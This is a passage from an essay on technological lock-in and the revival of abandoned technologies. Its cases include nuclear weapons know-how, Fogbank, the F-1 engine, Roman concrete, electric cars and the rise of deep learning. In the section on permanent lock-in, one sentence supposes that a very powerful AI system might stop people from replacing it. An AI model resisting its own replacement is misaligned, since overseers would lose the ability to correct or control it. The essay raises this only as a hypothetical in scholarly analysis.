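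Even a visit might not be enough, because the makers didn't know which features mattered. One laser worked only because of an electrical property of its transformer that people then thought insignificant. The source laboratory also supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the mistaken impression that the shape had to be very exact. One laboratory found these electrodes impossible to make, and Collins puts the avoidable loss at perhaps six months and £2,000. But another laboratory filed the shapes roughly by hand and an American one used aluminium banister rail, both with complete success.

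Some of the missing knowledge was secret rather than tacit. One of the Canadians told Collins that a published article is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it", and British universities were wary of helping competitors. But publishing more detail didn't completely solve the problem. When a later article included scale drawings and part numbers, an American laboratory that wanted to follow it began by phoning the authors, and then decided to make the electrodes from a different material.

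Other groups could also find the answers themselves. A British government laboratory and a French one were at most six months behind the Canadians in building a more advanced version of the laser. But both laboratories already had many laser physicists, and an abandoned technology may have no such experts left.

### Can people uninvent something?

Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi applied Collins's idea to nuclear weapons in a 1995 article that MacKenzie (1996) reprinted in *Knowing Machines*. They accept that textbook physics will survive anything short of a social catastrophe, but tacit knowledge exists only in people. If everyone stopped designing and making the weapons for about two generations, the last designers would die without successors. Later builders could not simply copy the surviving diagrams and objects, and would in a sense have to invent the weapons again.

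In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, MacKenzie and Spinardi give as part of their evidence that copying the bomb took as long as inventing it. A spy gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of an American design in 1945, but Soviet physicists still needed four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken over the original. Britain also took longer than the Americans, although some of its scientists had worked on the American project. Missing skill doesn't fully explain these delays, since the Soviet Union also had to build a new industry in a country devastated by war. MacKenzie and Spinardi's interviews with nearly fifty current and former laboratory staff are more direct evidence about skill. The designers they interviewed insisted that computer programs had not replaced human judgement.

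One objection is that later builders would know an atomic bomb can be built. MacKenzie and Spinardi agree that this matters a lot. Before 1945, several governments doubted that a bomb was feasible enough to justify the expense; afterwards, they could commit money with confidence. MacKenzie and Spinardi also concede that neighbouring industries preserve some of the relevant skills, and that a later builder might accept a cruder design.

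Better tools would also help, though perhaps less than one would expect. Countries that bought modern equipment still needed time to learn to use it. Computer models have the further weakness that they can't reveal problems caused by something left out of them. When the United States stopped testing for three years from 1958, staff came to trust their calculations more, but a later test showed that they had severely underestimated the effects of ageing.

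These concessions reduce uninvention to a long delay. MacKenzie and Spinardi themselves compare tacit knowledge to friction. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, likewise treats irreversibility as a matter of degree, and thinks a state could probably rearm if it disregarded time and cost. Ritchie borrows a distinction between weak decline, in which people stop making something but the equipment and expertise remain, and strong decline, in which the equipment and expertise are also gone.

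The completion conjecture has no deadline, so a delay doesn't contradict it. But Ritchie's rearming state is very determined, and few people will ever want a neglected engine or reactor as badly. Reviving an ordinary rival design could cost so much that nobody tries.

### Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a classified material that the United States made in the 1980s for a submarine-launched warhead. When the National Nuclear Security Administration needed more of it to refurbish the warheads, it could not make any. According to the official audit, quoted in Fox News' *Nuclear Warhead Upgrade Delayed; Government Labs Forgot How to Make Parts*, the agency had kept few records, and almost all the staff who knew the process had retired or left. domain-b's *US forgets how to manufacture Trident missile warhead component* (2009) notes that the old plant was also gone by the end of the 1990s.

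*Nuclear Weapons*, a 2009 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), put the cost at $69 million and the delay at a year or more. The $69 million is about 3% of the $2.1 billion that the agency GAO audited thought it had spent on refurbishing warheads and bombs between 2003 and 2008.

Lost knowledge was only part of the problem. The agency knew in advance that it lacked the knowledge, people and facilities, and had planned to build a new plant early, practise in an existing pilot plant and consider a substitute material. But the new plant opened about a year late, after an unrealistic building schedule and disagreements over safety rules, and the agency did not use the pilot plant as planned. A commentary from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation blames poor management at least as much as the shortage of trained staff. The agency eventually succeeded, and in answers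 that the Center published, it described the new Fogbank as at least as good as the old.

### The F-1 engine

Five F-1 engines lifted each Saturn V, the rocket that took astronauts to the Moon. Sixty-five of these engines flew between 1967 and 1973, according to *Blast from the Past* (2013). The plans survive, despite a popular story that NASA lost them.

When NASA wanted to learn from the Saturn V's F-1 engine forty years later, its engineers collected parts from museums and displays and scanned them in 3D to make computer models, as Physics Today's *NASA tests Saturn V engine parts* (2013) describes. Young engineers took an engine apart and refurbished its gas generator, which drives the pump that feeds the engine. They fired the generator for 20 seconds on 10 January 2013 and recorded data that nobody had collected in the 1960s, according to NASA's *F-1 Engine at the Marshall Center*.

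Getting an old part to run is much easier than making a new engine. *NASA Ingenieure starten und testen mächtigen F-1 Antriebs-Motor für SLS-Rakete* lists the next steps as making one new component by modern methods, comparing it with the original, and working up to testing the gas generator and pump of an updated engine, the F-1B. NASA has not put the F-1 back into production, and hasn't needed to, because its Space Launch System, which uses other engines, took off in 2022 with more thrust than a Saturn V.

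### Roman concrete

Roman builders mixed lime with volcanic ash to make a concrete that has lasted two thousand years in some buildings. Their high-strength mortar remained in use until the Middle Ages, according to *Sustainable Mortars for Application in the Cultural Heritage Field*.

The Roman architect Vitruvius left instructions for making concrete in the first century BC, and scholars took him to mean slaked lime, which is lime already combined with water. In 2023 researchers proposed that the Romans had instead used "hot mixing", in which quicklime, the dry and highly reactive form, goes straight into the mixture and heats it. Lumps of lime remain in the finished concrete. When water enters a crack, it dissolves some of the lime, which then recrystallizes and fills the gap.

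The eruption of Vesuvius in AD 79 preserved the evidence needed to check this by burying a building site at Pompeii during construction. Smithsonian Magazine's *This Ancient Construction Site in the Ruins of Pompeii* reports that researchers compared samples from finished walls, unfinished walls and piles of dry material, and concluded in December 2025 that the builders had used hot mixing. Cyprus Mail's *Scientists discover secrets of ancient Roman concrete at Pompeii* (2025) notes that Vitruvius was writing roughly a century before the eruption, so his account may have been accurate for his own time.

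Evidence from one site can't show how all Romans made concrete, and Live Science's *This has re-written our understanding of Roman concrete manufacture* cautions that it is hard to tell how common hot mixing was. Hot mixing also may not fully explain the concrete's durability. *Mineralized carbonates contribute to the millennial durability of Roman concrete*, a study of a sample from Hadrian's Villa, points to carbonates as another contributor. We also see only the Roman buildings that lasted, which makes the average Roman mix look better than it was.

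The long delay in working out how the Romans made concrete is poor evidence that their method was hard to recover. Hardly anyone was looking for it for most of that time, and builders have had modern cement since the nineteenth century. People could again build large concrete structures well before they understood how the Romans had done it.

### How quickly organizations forget

Economists have tried to measure forgetting in factories. In the simplest model of learning by doing, a firm's cost per unit depends on how many units it has ever made, so the cost can only fall. In *Learning and Forgetting*, C. Lanier Benkard found that aircraft production data did not fit this model but did fit one in which experience wears away unless new production replaces it.

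Suppose a firm loses a fraction $d$ of its experience each year, and its cost per unit falls by 20% whenever its experience doubles. If it makes nothing for five years, it keeps $(1-d)^5$ of the experience it had. The table shows how much the result depends on $d$. The rates are illustrative.

| Experience lost per year | Experience left after five idle years | Cost of the next unit, compared with before the break |
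|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59% | 18% higher |
| 20% | 33% | 43% higher |
| 40% | 8% | 128% higher |

At the highest rate of forgetting, a firm with experience equivalent to building 100 aircraft would restart with the equivalent of eight. That would be expensive, but the firm built its first aircraft with no experience of that type. In this kind of economic model, forgetting moves a firm back towards the start of its learning curve but never leaves it worse off than a beginner.

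Not everyone agrees that firms forget so easily. The Minneapolis Fed's *Is forgetting a problem* describes research on strikes at two aircraft makers, including Lockheed, which was then building the L-1011 airliner. Costs rose slightly around each strike and soon returned to their usual level. Supervisors and managers had replaced the strikers on the production line, so the firm still had people who knew the work. But strikers return when a strike ends, whereas a permanent factory closure removes both the workers and the managers.

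Benkard also found that only some of a firm's experience carries over from one generation of aircraft to the next. A firm that drops a design but keeps making similar products should therefore lose less of its know-how than one that leaves the industry.

### Skills in small groups

A skill may also fade while people still practise it, if there are too few of them. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed this to explain why Tasmanians seem to have lost some complex tools after rising seas cut them off from mainland Australia.

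In Henrich's model, each of $N$ learners tries to copy the most skilled person of the previous generation. The typical learner falls short of the teacher by an amount $\alpha$. But results vary, with a spread $\beta$, and a few learners do better than the teacher through luck or insight. The next generation copies the best of them. From one generation to the next, the best person's skill changes on average by

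$$-\alpha + \beta(\ln N + 0.577).$$

A larger group has more chances to produce an exceptional learner, which is why $N$ appears in the formula. Skill declines if the group is smaller than

$$N^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 0.577}.$$

Harder skills need much larger groups to maintain them. A group needs about 230 learners if the typical shortfall is six times the spread, and about 620 if it is seven times the spread.

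The result depends on the assumptions. *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* reports that Bentley and O'Brien question whether exceptional learners are as common as the model assumes, and whether people pick out the most skilled person to copy. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* (Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes, 2014) found that population matters much less under a different definition of complexity.

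The evidence from real people is mixed as well. In a paper aeroplane experiment in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, the planes improved over the generations when participants could see one earlier plane, but not when they could see two or four, perhaps because they had too much to remember. The same paper cites a review of the archaeology which found that Tasmanians lost simple bone tools but kept making canoes, clothes and more complex stone tools. *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory* mentions other small populations that have kept very complex technologies.

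Contact between groups may matter more for preserving skills than the size of any one group. In the simulations reported in *Insights into drivers of mobility and cultural dynamics of African hunter–gatherers*, scattered camps kept useful skills as long as they adopted them from distant camps at least as fast as they lost them. Similarly, a few dozen engineers working on a neglected design in one building might lose a difficult technique when two of them retire, but could relearn it if another laboratory still used it.

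### What decides the cost of revival

Documents are easy to keep, but they record only what the makers thought was important. Nobody would have written down the property of the transformer that made one TEA laser work. A surviving object has such features whether or not anyone noticed them, so taking apart an engine can be worthwhile even when its plans still exist. But a finished object may not reveal the steps that produced it. Roman walls stood in plain view for centuries, but researchers learned how the builders had mixed the concrete only from an abandoned building site.

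Living practitioners can save the most time, because they can look at a failed attempt and suggest what went wrong. They are also the first to disappear. The suppliers go next, and a perfect recipe is of little use without the ingredients. *Vitruvian binders in Venice* describes how Roman builders shipped volcanic ash from the Bay of Naples around the Mediterranean. Where they had none, they used crushed brick, which made a weaker mortar.

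The cost also depends on whether people want an exact copy or only something that does the same job. An exact copy is most valuable when nobody can fully test a substitute. The United States refurbishes its warheads without test explosions, so it had a strong reason to reproduce the original Fogbank. Rocket engineers can test a redesigned part by firing it on a test stand, so they can use modern methods. The completion conjecture requires only that people can do the same job, which is usually cheaper than making an exact copy.

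Fogbank, the F-1 and Roman concrete had all worked at full scale before people stopped making them. Many rival designs, such as the molten-salt reactor, never reached full scale. Reviving such a design means finishing the invention, and its funders can't be sure that it will work.

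## What ends a lock-in, and what would make one permanent?

A lock-in ends when somebody expects the gains from leaving the dominant design to cover the cost of switching. It becomes permanent if people can no longer build the rival design by then. Electric cars show that a lock-in can end after most of a century. They had lost nearly all of the American market to petrol cars by 1914, but now make up more than a quarter of new cars worldwide.

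### How petrol won

American manufacturers built 4,192 cars in 1900. Steam powered 1,681 of them, electricity 1,575 (38%) and petrol 936, according to the census figures in Foreman-Peck's *'Technological Lock-in' and the Power Source for the Motor Car*. Electric cars were clean and quiet and didn't need a hand crank to start. But they cost about twice as much as petrol cars on average, and their heavy batteries took hours to recharge.

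In *Car Wars*, Rhodes (2014) puts the usual range of early electric cars at 40 to 60 miles on good, flat roads. That was enough for a city, but most early buyers were rich men who wanted to tour the countryside, where few places had electricity. Petrol was easier to find, because oil companies already distributed it nationwide along with kerosene. From 1908 Ford's Model T made petrol cars much cheaper, and in 1912 Cadillac began selling cars with an electric starter instead of a crank.

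Hopes for a better battery may also have hurt sales of electric cars. Thomas Edison announced in 1901 that a breakthrough was near, but the new battery didn't properly reach the market until 1909, and it wasn't the breakthrough he had promised. The historian David Kirsch thinks that in the meantime many people who wanted an electric car bought a petrol car or no car at all.

### Was it an accident?

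Taalbi and Nielsen (2021), in *The role of energy infrastructure in shaping early adoption*, blame the slow spread of electricity for petrol cars prevailing over electric ones. They used data on more than 36,000 American car models to estimate what influenced manufacturers' choice of technology, then simulated a history in which power grids spread 15 or 20 years earlier. In the simulation, this tipped the balance towards electric cars, especially in big cities. In Scientific American's *The New Deal Came Too Late for Electric Vehicles*, they say the most plausible alternative was a dual system, with electric cars in cities and petrol cars for touring and the countryside. Manufacturers stayed with petrol even after electricity reached most of the country, which Taalbi and Nielsen take as a sign of lock-in.

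Foreman-Peck thinks petrol cars won on merit. Manufacturers in the United States, Britain, France and Germany all settled on petrol despite different fuel prices, roads and laws, and did so before mass production gave petrol cars an advantage. The steam-powered Locomobile outsold every petrol car of its time, yet steam cars died out. Foreman-Peck calculates that with an even chance in each country, steam would have lost in all four only about 6% of the time.

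That calculation treats the countries as four independent trials, but carmakers copied one another across borders. Henry Ford, for example, studied a part from a crashed French car to learn why it was so strong and light. If the four countries amounted to only two independent trials, steam would have had a 25% chance of losing both.

Foreman-Peck's figures also partly support Taalbi and Nielsen. Germany had cheaper electricity than Britain, and 13% of the German firms that started making cars between 1895 and 1904 chose electric power, compared with 6% of British firms. But 85% of the German firms chose petrol. An earlier grid would probably have kept more electric cars in cities, but whether it would have made them the dominant design is less clear.

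Electric vehicles never quite disappeared. Factories used electric forklifts, and Britain adopted electric milk floats after its national grid made power cheaper in the 1930s. So people still knew how to build electric vehicles and only had to work out how to make one that could compete with petrol cars.

### What brought electric cars back

In *Escaping Lock-in*, Cowan and Hulten (1996) listed six things that could end petrol's dominance: a crisis in the existing technology, regulation, a technological breakthrough, a change in taste, niche markets and new scientific results. They doubted that a switch would come quickly, but thought regulation might create enough niche markets for electric cars to start benefiting from increasing returns.

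The International Energy Agency (IEA) now expects electric cars to make up 29% of car sales worldwide in 2026, according to *Quarterly sales of electric cars break records in several key markets* (2026). The share was 25% in 2025, and the IEA's *Global EV Outlook 2026* (2026) puts it at nearly 55% in China and just under 10% in the United States. These figures include plug-in hybrids, which also have a petrol engine. Battery-only cars made up about 16% of world sales in 2025. Cowan and Hulten were right to expect slow change, since only about 5% of the world's cars were electric almost thirty years after they wrote.

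In about 2005, the prevailing view was that fuel cells, which make electricity from hydrogen, would power most long-range clean cars. In *Global Coordination Challenges in the Transition to Clean Technology*, Dugoua and Dumas (2023) used patents to show that nearly all the big carmakers switched from fuel cells to batteries within a few years of one another, around 2008. They attribute the switch mainly to progress outside the car industry, in batteries for consumer electronics. National policies had less influence at that stage, partly because governments were backing different technologies. Public research spending on fuel cells tended to follow the carmakers' patents.

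Niche markets also helped electric cars. Tesla started with luxury cars, whose buyers could afford expensive batteries. Hybrids such as Toyota's Prius used a petrol engine to make up for weak batteries and needed no charging stations. They worked as a gateway between petrol and electric cars, much as the rotary converter did between AC and DC.

Regulation mattered more once electric cars were on sale. European sales rose by more than 30% in 2025 after the European Union tightened its limits on carbon dioxide emissions. In the United States, sales in the last quarter of 2025 were 45% lower than a year earlier, after tax credits ended in September, though some people had rushed to buy before the deadline. Public money for charging stations may have a longer-lasting effect. Researchers at MIT CEEPR, an energy policy centre, found that the first stations in an area had a lasting and growing influence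 on how many people bought electric cars.

Electric cars already had a quarter of the market when war in the Middle East pushed up fuel prices in 2026, so that crisis can't explain why the lock-in began to weaken. World sales of electric cars did rise by 35% between the first and second quarters of that year. The effect of changing tastes is harder to assess, since people may like electric cars more simply because the cars have improved. The effect of scientific results is hard to separate from that of the battery breakthroughs that depended on them.

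### When is it worth switching?

Suppose a rival design would be worth $g$ more each year than the dominant one. Moving to it costs $S$, and developing it until it is good enough costs another $C$. The discount rate $r$ measures impatience: at a rate of 10%, 110 next year is worth 100 now. A gain of $g$ a year for ever is then worth $g/r$ now, so it pays to switch when

$$\frac{g}{r} > S + C.$$

In this invented example, the gain is 6 a year, the switching cost is 60 and the catch-up cost is 40:

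| Discount rate | Value now of the yearly gain | Total cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 200 | 100 | Switch |
| 10% | 60 | 100 | Stay |

A society with a discount rate below 6% would leave this lock-in and one with a higher rate would keep it, even if they agreed about how good the rival was.

Even the patient society stays locked in if development takes too long. At a discount rate of 3%, gains that start ten years later are worth 149, which still justifies the cost. If they start 25 years later, they are worth only 96, which does not.

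The condition describes a private decision, so it counts only the gains that go to whoever pays for the switch. If a company could collect only 40% of the gain, it would get 2.4 a year, worth 80 at a discount rate of 3%, and would not switch. So the entrepreneurs Liebowitz and Margolis rely on could pass up a switch that is worthwhile overall. A carmaker, for example, can't charge everyone who benefits from cleaner air.

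The return of the electric car fits this condition fairly well. Makers of phones and laptops paid much of the catch-up cost, because they wanted better batteries for their own products. Expensive petrol and emissions rules raised the yearly gain, and subsidies and charging stations reduced the cost of switching. Drivers can also avoid much of the switching cost by waiting until their old car wears out.

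The gain from switching may also depend on how many other people switch. Krugman (1989), in *History vs. Expectations*, models an economy in which an industry becomes more productive as it grows but moving between industries is costly. If people discount the future heavily, whichever industry starts ahead wins. If they are patient and can move fairly quickly, the other industry can win simply because everyone expects it to.

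### How could a lock-in become permanent?

Suppose that each year there is a small chance $\lambda$ that someone revives a neglected design, and a small chance $\mu$ that the opportunity closes for good. If both rates stay constant, the chance that neither event has happened after $t$ years is $e^{-(\lambda+\mu)t}$. Adding up the chances that the window closes at each moment before anyone has revived the design gives

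$$\int_0^\infty \mu e^{-(\lambda+\mu)t}\,dt = \frac{\mu}{\lambda+\mu}.$$

This is the probability that nobody ever builds the design. The numbers below are invented:

| Window | Chance of revival per year | Chance of closing per year | Average time until it would close | Probability that the design is never built |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-closing | 1% | 0.1% | 1,000 years | 9% |
| Fast-closing | 1% | 5% | 20 years | 83% |

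The chance that a design ever returns depends only on the ratio between the rate of revival and the rate at which the window for revival closes. A design that people are very unlikely to revive this century will still probably return if the window closes even more slowly. If the window never closes, revival is certain in the long run, which is roughly what the technological completion conjecture predicts.

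But the chance of revival may not stay constant. If it starts at 1% a year and shrinks by 2% of its value each year, as experts retire and suppliers close, there is a 61% chance that nobody ever revives the design, even if the window stays open for ever. Lock-in can become permanent in this way only if the chance keeps falling towards zero. If people always had even a 0.1% chance each year of reinventing the design from scratch, someone would eventually succeed. Bostrom expects better tools to make neglected technologies easier to develop, which would raise the chance of revival over time.

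The window for moving to a rival design could close if, for example, the dominant design became so good that nobody would gain by switching. In that case people would lose little, unless the rival had some benefit that its makers couldn't charge for. But the window could reopen if people's needs changed. Petrol cars may have seemed good enough in 1950, when few people worried about carbon dioxide.

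A lock-in could also become permanent if the dominant design changes the world irreversibly. It might use up a material that a rival design needs or, if it were a very powerful AI system, stop people from replacing it. But not every irreversible change protects the dominant design. Carbon dioxide from petrol cars will affect the climate for a very long time, and this has given people more reason to switch away from them.

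Finally, research might end everywhere, through extinction or a lasting ban, but the conjecture makes an exception for this case. The irreversible change is therefore the most serious threat to the conjecture, because it could keep an important capability out of reach even while research continued.

### Does a long search find everything useful?

The convergence argument is that people who search long enough will find every useful technology, whatever route they take. Foreman-Peck compares the petrol car to the Tasmanian wolf, which evolved separately from the dog but ended up looking much like it. The return of the electric car also supports the argument, since people came back to a design they had mostly given up.

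The contingency argument is that there are too many possible designs to search, so what people find depends on where they start. Mabrok (2026), in *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge*, makes this argument about scientific theories. Scientists usually make whatever small change most improves their current theory, like a walker who always heads downhill and stops in the nearest valley, though there may be a deeper one over the next ridge. Mabrok thinks scientific revolutions are too rare and too modest to explore many of the alternatives. In developing quantum mechanics, for example, physicists gave up determinism but kept using differential equations.

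One of Mabrok's examples is the theory of how wings produce lift. The standard theory dates from the early twentieth century and works only for wings with a single sharp trailing edge. In 2022 Haithem Taha and a colleague published a more general theory based on a nineteenth-century principle of mechanics that the pioneers of flight could have used but didn't.

This shows that a useful idea can go unused for a century, but that someone may eventually pick it up. We can't tell how typical that is, because nobody can list the good ideas that are still forgotten. Engineers also built excellent aircraft with the older theory, even though it explained flight less well.

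The time needed to find a working design depends more on the share of possible designs that work than on the total number. Suppose a machine involves 40 yes-or-no choices, which allows about 1.1 trillion designs. Testing them all at a million a year would take more than a million years. But if one design in a million provides the capability people want, five years of random testing at the same rate would have a 99.3% chance of finding one.

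If only one design in a trillion has some further property, such as being easy to check, the same five years of searching would have about a one in 200,000 chance of finding one. People who search for the property deliberately may need far fewer trials. But if they start from the dominant design and keep only the changes that improve its performance, they may never reach a design that has the property.

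## How did deep learning come to dominate AI research?

Deep learning took over AI research after 2012, mainly because neural networks kept improving as researchers gave them more data and computing power, while rival designs improved much less. Researchers could demonstrate this only once the right chips, software and contests existed, and chipmakers and programmers have since increasingly built their tools around neural networks. Merit probably explains most of deep learning's initial takeover, but path dependence explains more of its continued dominance.

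### The argument from merit

In *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Rich Sutton (2019) argued that methods which can use ever more computing power eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge. Researchers build what they know into a program, which helps at first, but then progress stalls and a simpler method with far more computing power overtakes it. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on searching through enormous numbers of moves, which dismayed researchers who had tried to give programs an understanding of chess. The same thing happened in Go about twenty years later, with programs that also learned by playing against themselves.

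Until the mid-1980s, most AI research was symbolic: people wrote down facts and rules for a program to reason with. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) mentions a medical program of this kind that diagnosed a man with a disease of the female reproductive system, because nobody had encoded a rule connecting the disease to the patient's sex, and a faster computer could not supply that rule.

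Neural networks made much better use of faster computers. In the 2012 ImageNet contest, programs had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (Dotan and Milli, 2020) reports that AlexNet, the only neural network entered, got 16.4% wrong. The best error rate in the previous two years, when nobody had entered a neural network, was 25.8%. AlexNet had nearly the same design as a 1989 network, but it had 60 million adjustable numbers instead of about 10,000.

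Later work made the benefit of size predictable. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a paper from Google DeepMind, cite a study of language models in which prediction error fell smoothly as computing power increased by six orders of magnitude. The relationship was a power law, which we can write as

$$L = aC^{-b},$$

where $L$ is the error, $C$ is the computing power used in training, and $a$ and $b$ are constants. If $b$ is 0.05, for illustration, ten times as much computing cuts the error by 11%, and a million times as much cuts it in half. These are expensive improvements, but a company can estimate them before paying for them.

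Sutton's argument supports learning and search in general, though, not just neural networks, and many other designs learn from data. It also treats computing power as interchangeable, when a design can only benefit from the kind of computing that affordable chips provide.

### Chips made for video games

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Sara Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Neural networks are one of the paper's main examples.

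A neural network layer of 1,000 units with 1,000 inputs needs a million multiplications, none of which depends on the result of another. An ordinary processor, or CPU, can follow almost any instructions but does relatively few things at once. A graphics processing unit (GPU) does many simple calculations at once, which is what a video game needs to fill a screen. This also happens to suit neural networks very well. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network to recognize cats. A year later, researchers did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

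Most of the necessary ideas were decades old by then. Hooker dates backpropagation, the procedure for calculating how to adjust a network's weights, to 1963, and says researchers reinvented it twice. Engineers made specialized chips for neural networks around 1990, but these had too few buyers to fund further development. Gamers funded the development of GPUs, much as phone and laptop buyers later funded the development of the batteries that electric cars needed.

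Software favoured symbolic AI too. Most AI students had to learn LISP or Prolog, programming languages that handled logical rules well but were awkward for building neural networks.

This history explains the timing of neural networks' success better than the cause. For decades, the available tools suited symbolic AI better, yet neural networks still overtook it. Without video games, neural networks would probably have succeeded later, but they gained so much from parallel chips that somebody would have had a strong reason to build such chips anyway.

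A more serious worry is that other good designs still lack suitable chips. In a spiking network, units respond only when their inputs change, as neurons in the brain do, which saves energy. Fishman and Hancox-Li (2022), in *Should attention be all we need?*, say that researchers have known about these networks since the 1990s but have made little use of them, largely because they are hard to run on standard hardware. This doesn't show that spiking networks would have been better. As Hooker concedes, it is hard to tell whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

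Hooker reports that a new chip typically costs $30–80 million, takes two to three years to produce, and makes money only if it stays in use for more than three years. Chipmakers therefore have little reason to test alternatives, and the safe choice is a chip that speeds up calculations neural networks already rely on. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises a similar concern about competition within deep learning. It warns that chips designed for transformers, the type of network behind most chatbots, could hold back text diffusion, which typically refines a whole passage at once instead of writing it word by word.

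### Software that penalizes unusual designs

Google researchers Barham and Isard argued in *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut* (2019) that engineers were getting better at speeding up existing kinds of model while making new kinds harder to try. Programmers write very fast code by hand for a few common operations, and researchers build their models from those. A researcher who needs a different operation has to write equally fast code for it or accept a slow program.

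Barham and Isard ran into this problem with capsule networks, an image-recognition design meant to better represent how the parts of an object fit together. These networks ran reasonably well on CPUs but badly on GPUs and similar chips. The easiest fix was to build them from standard operations, but this required copying about a hundred times more data than necessary. Tools that automatically generate fast code could not solve the problem. In a test on a common operation, one tool searched for an hour and still produced code eight times slower than it should have been.

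The tools sometimes worked. In one case, an automatic search found code for an operation that beat the hand-written version after about 17 minutes of searching. But a full program may contain many such operations, and a researcher testing a speculative idea may need to change the program every day.

Capsule networks are themselves neural networks, so even a fairly modest departure from the usual design can put a model at a disadvantage. A large enough improvement would still be worth the effort, since companies pay engineers to optimize any operation that many people want. The disadvantage mostly protects deep learning from designs that start out slightly worse, or that would need years of work before their value was clear.

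### Why contests rewarded size

Koch and Peterson trace deep learning's dominance to a change in how the US government judged AI research. From the 1960s, its military research agency, DARPA, gave a few famous researchers millions of dollars a year with little supervision. Some DARPA managers lacked the expertise to assess the work and judged presentations partly by how nervous the speaker looked. By the late 1980s, many of the researchers' promises had failed and much of the money had gone.

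In 1985 a DARPA manager, Allen Sears, proposed holding contests instead. Researchers would run their programs on data they had not used in development, such as recorded speech, and the researchers with the most accurate program would win a grant. Everyone had to share their methods. This kind of standard test is called a benchmark.

The first contest, in 1987, compared a rule-based speech recognizer with a statistical one that learned from data. The statistical program won narrowly that year and easily the next. Linguists had dismissed statistical methods as "dumb engineering", and the contest helped these methods get a fair evaluation.

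However, the contests scored only accuracy. A network that made slightly fewer mistakes won, even if it was ten times larger, cost ten times as much to run, and nobody could explain how it reached its answers. Machine learning papers had often included a graph showing how much data a method needed to reach a given accuracy. Koch and Peterson say that tables of accuracy scores largely replaced these graphs, so researchers got less credit for methods that could learn from a few examples.

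Benchmarks alone did not make deep learning dominant. For about 25 years after the first contest, several designs were popular at different times, including decision trees, which people can read as a series of questions, and support vector machines, which have a well-developed mathematical theory. All were reasonably accurate with the small datasets and slow computers of the time. Judging designs only on accuracy gave neural networks a large advantage only once data and computing power became plentiful.

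Koch and Peterson counted mentions of five approaches in 90,000 papers published at 14 leading venues between 1993 and 2018. The number of papers on neural networks grew enormously from 2013, while the number on the other approaches stayed about the same. Because the field was growing fast, the other approaches' share fell.

These counts fit both explanations, since researchers would also abandon the other approaches if neural networks were simply better. Koch and Peterson's 45 interviews provide more evidence of path dependence. A senior scientist at Apple described adding data and computing as the "path of least resistance", because it reliably brings some improvement while intellectual breakthroughs are unpredictable. By 2022, Google, Microsoft and Meta were together spending at least $20 billion a year on AI research, while the US government was spending a little over $6 billion, so companies'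 preference for predictable gains mattered a great deal. But interviews can't show that any of the neglected ideas would have worked.

Large institutions also influence what researchers test. In an interview with AIhub, Koch said that about a dozen institutions had created the datasets that account for at least half of all dataset use in machine learning.

A later version of the paper, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, describes a feedback loop between benchmarks and deep learning. Benchmarks reward accuracy, which large networks are best at. Because these networks are hard to understand, reviewers find it harder to judge them in other ways and rely even more on benchmarks. This is a plausible source of increasing returns, although it depended on the networks performing well.

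Benchmarks have also driven progress, which *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* calls undeniable even though it accepts many of the criticisms. The older system of trusting famous researchers had produced plenty of variety but few working programs.

### What would a fair comparison look like?

Dotan and Milli point out that neural networks had won contests before ImageNet. One Swiss team used them to win four computer vision contests between May 2011 and September 2012, but these wins had much less influence. ImageNet was special partly because of its size, with nearly 1.5 million images compared with about 20,000 in an older contest in 2010. AlexNet's victory at ImageNet therefore changed people's minds about how to test designs as well as which design was best. Researchers increasingly compared designs using huge amounts of data and computing power, which is where deep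 learning does best.

That choice also involves values. If only rich companies can afford the computing, they gain power over everyone else. Collecting personal data threatens privacy, and training large networks uses a lot of electricity. Dotan and Milli show that a more accurate design isn't necessarily better, though they don't show that another design would have been better overall once we count these harms.

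Unequal investment makes the comparison harder still. Suppose two designs would reach these accuracies (the figures are invented):

| | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Small investment | 80% | 65% |
| Large investment | 90% | 97% |

If funders test both designs cheaply, they will choose A, like the adopters in Arthur's second table. If they invest heavily only in B, they will see B beat A by 97% to 80% and conclude that it is 17 points better, although with equal investment the gap would be only 7 points. If a large investment would instead have raised A to 98%, they would have chosen the worse design and had no way of knowing.

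Fishman and Hancox-Li raise a similar doubt about transformers, which now often beat the older networks that used to dominate image recognition. They suggest that path dependence may partly explain this advantage. To find out, researchers would have to put comparable effort into improving the older networks.

Deep learning did face something close to a fair test. Around 2000, support vector machines and other rivals were more popular than neural networks, so they had at least as much research behind them. Neural networks still beat them once the chips and data were available, which is the best evidence that merit mattered. The result is weaker evidence about designs that researchers have neglected since 2012, because those designs have never had a similar chance.

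### Neural networks were once the neglected design

Deep learning is the strongest counterexample to permanent lock-in in AI. In 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt described an early neural network called the perceptron. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who preferred other approaches, published a book proving that simple perceptrons could not solve certain easy problems. Interest in neural networks collapsed, then revived in the 1980s when researchers showed that networks with extra layers could solve those problems. It faded again around 2000 because the networks were slow and unreliable to train. After 2012, neural networks came to dominate the field.

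A rival AI design can therefore come back, even twice. Bostrom's idea that general progress makes neglected technologies easier to develop also fits this case well, since the GPUs came from the games industry.

But neural networks had advantages that another neglected design might lack. A small group of researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, kept working on them while they were out of fashion, so their tacit knowledge survived. Testing them was also cheap enough that a university team could train a network on a few graphics cards and beat the best program in the world.

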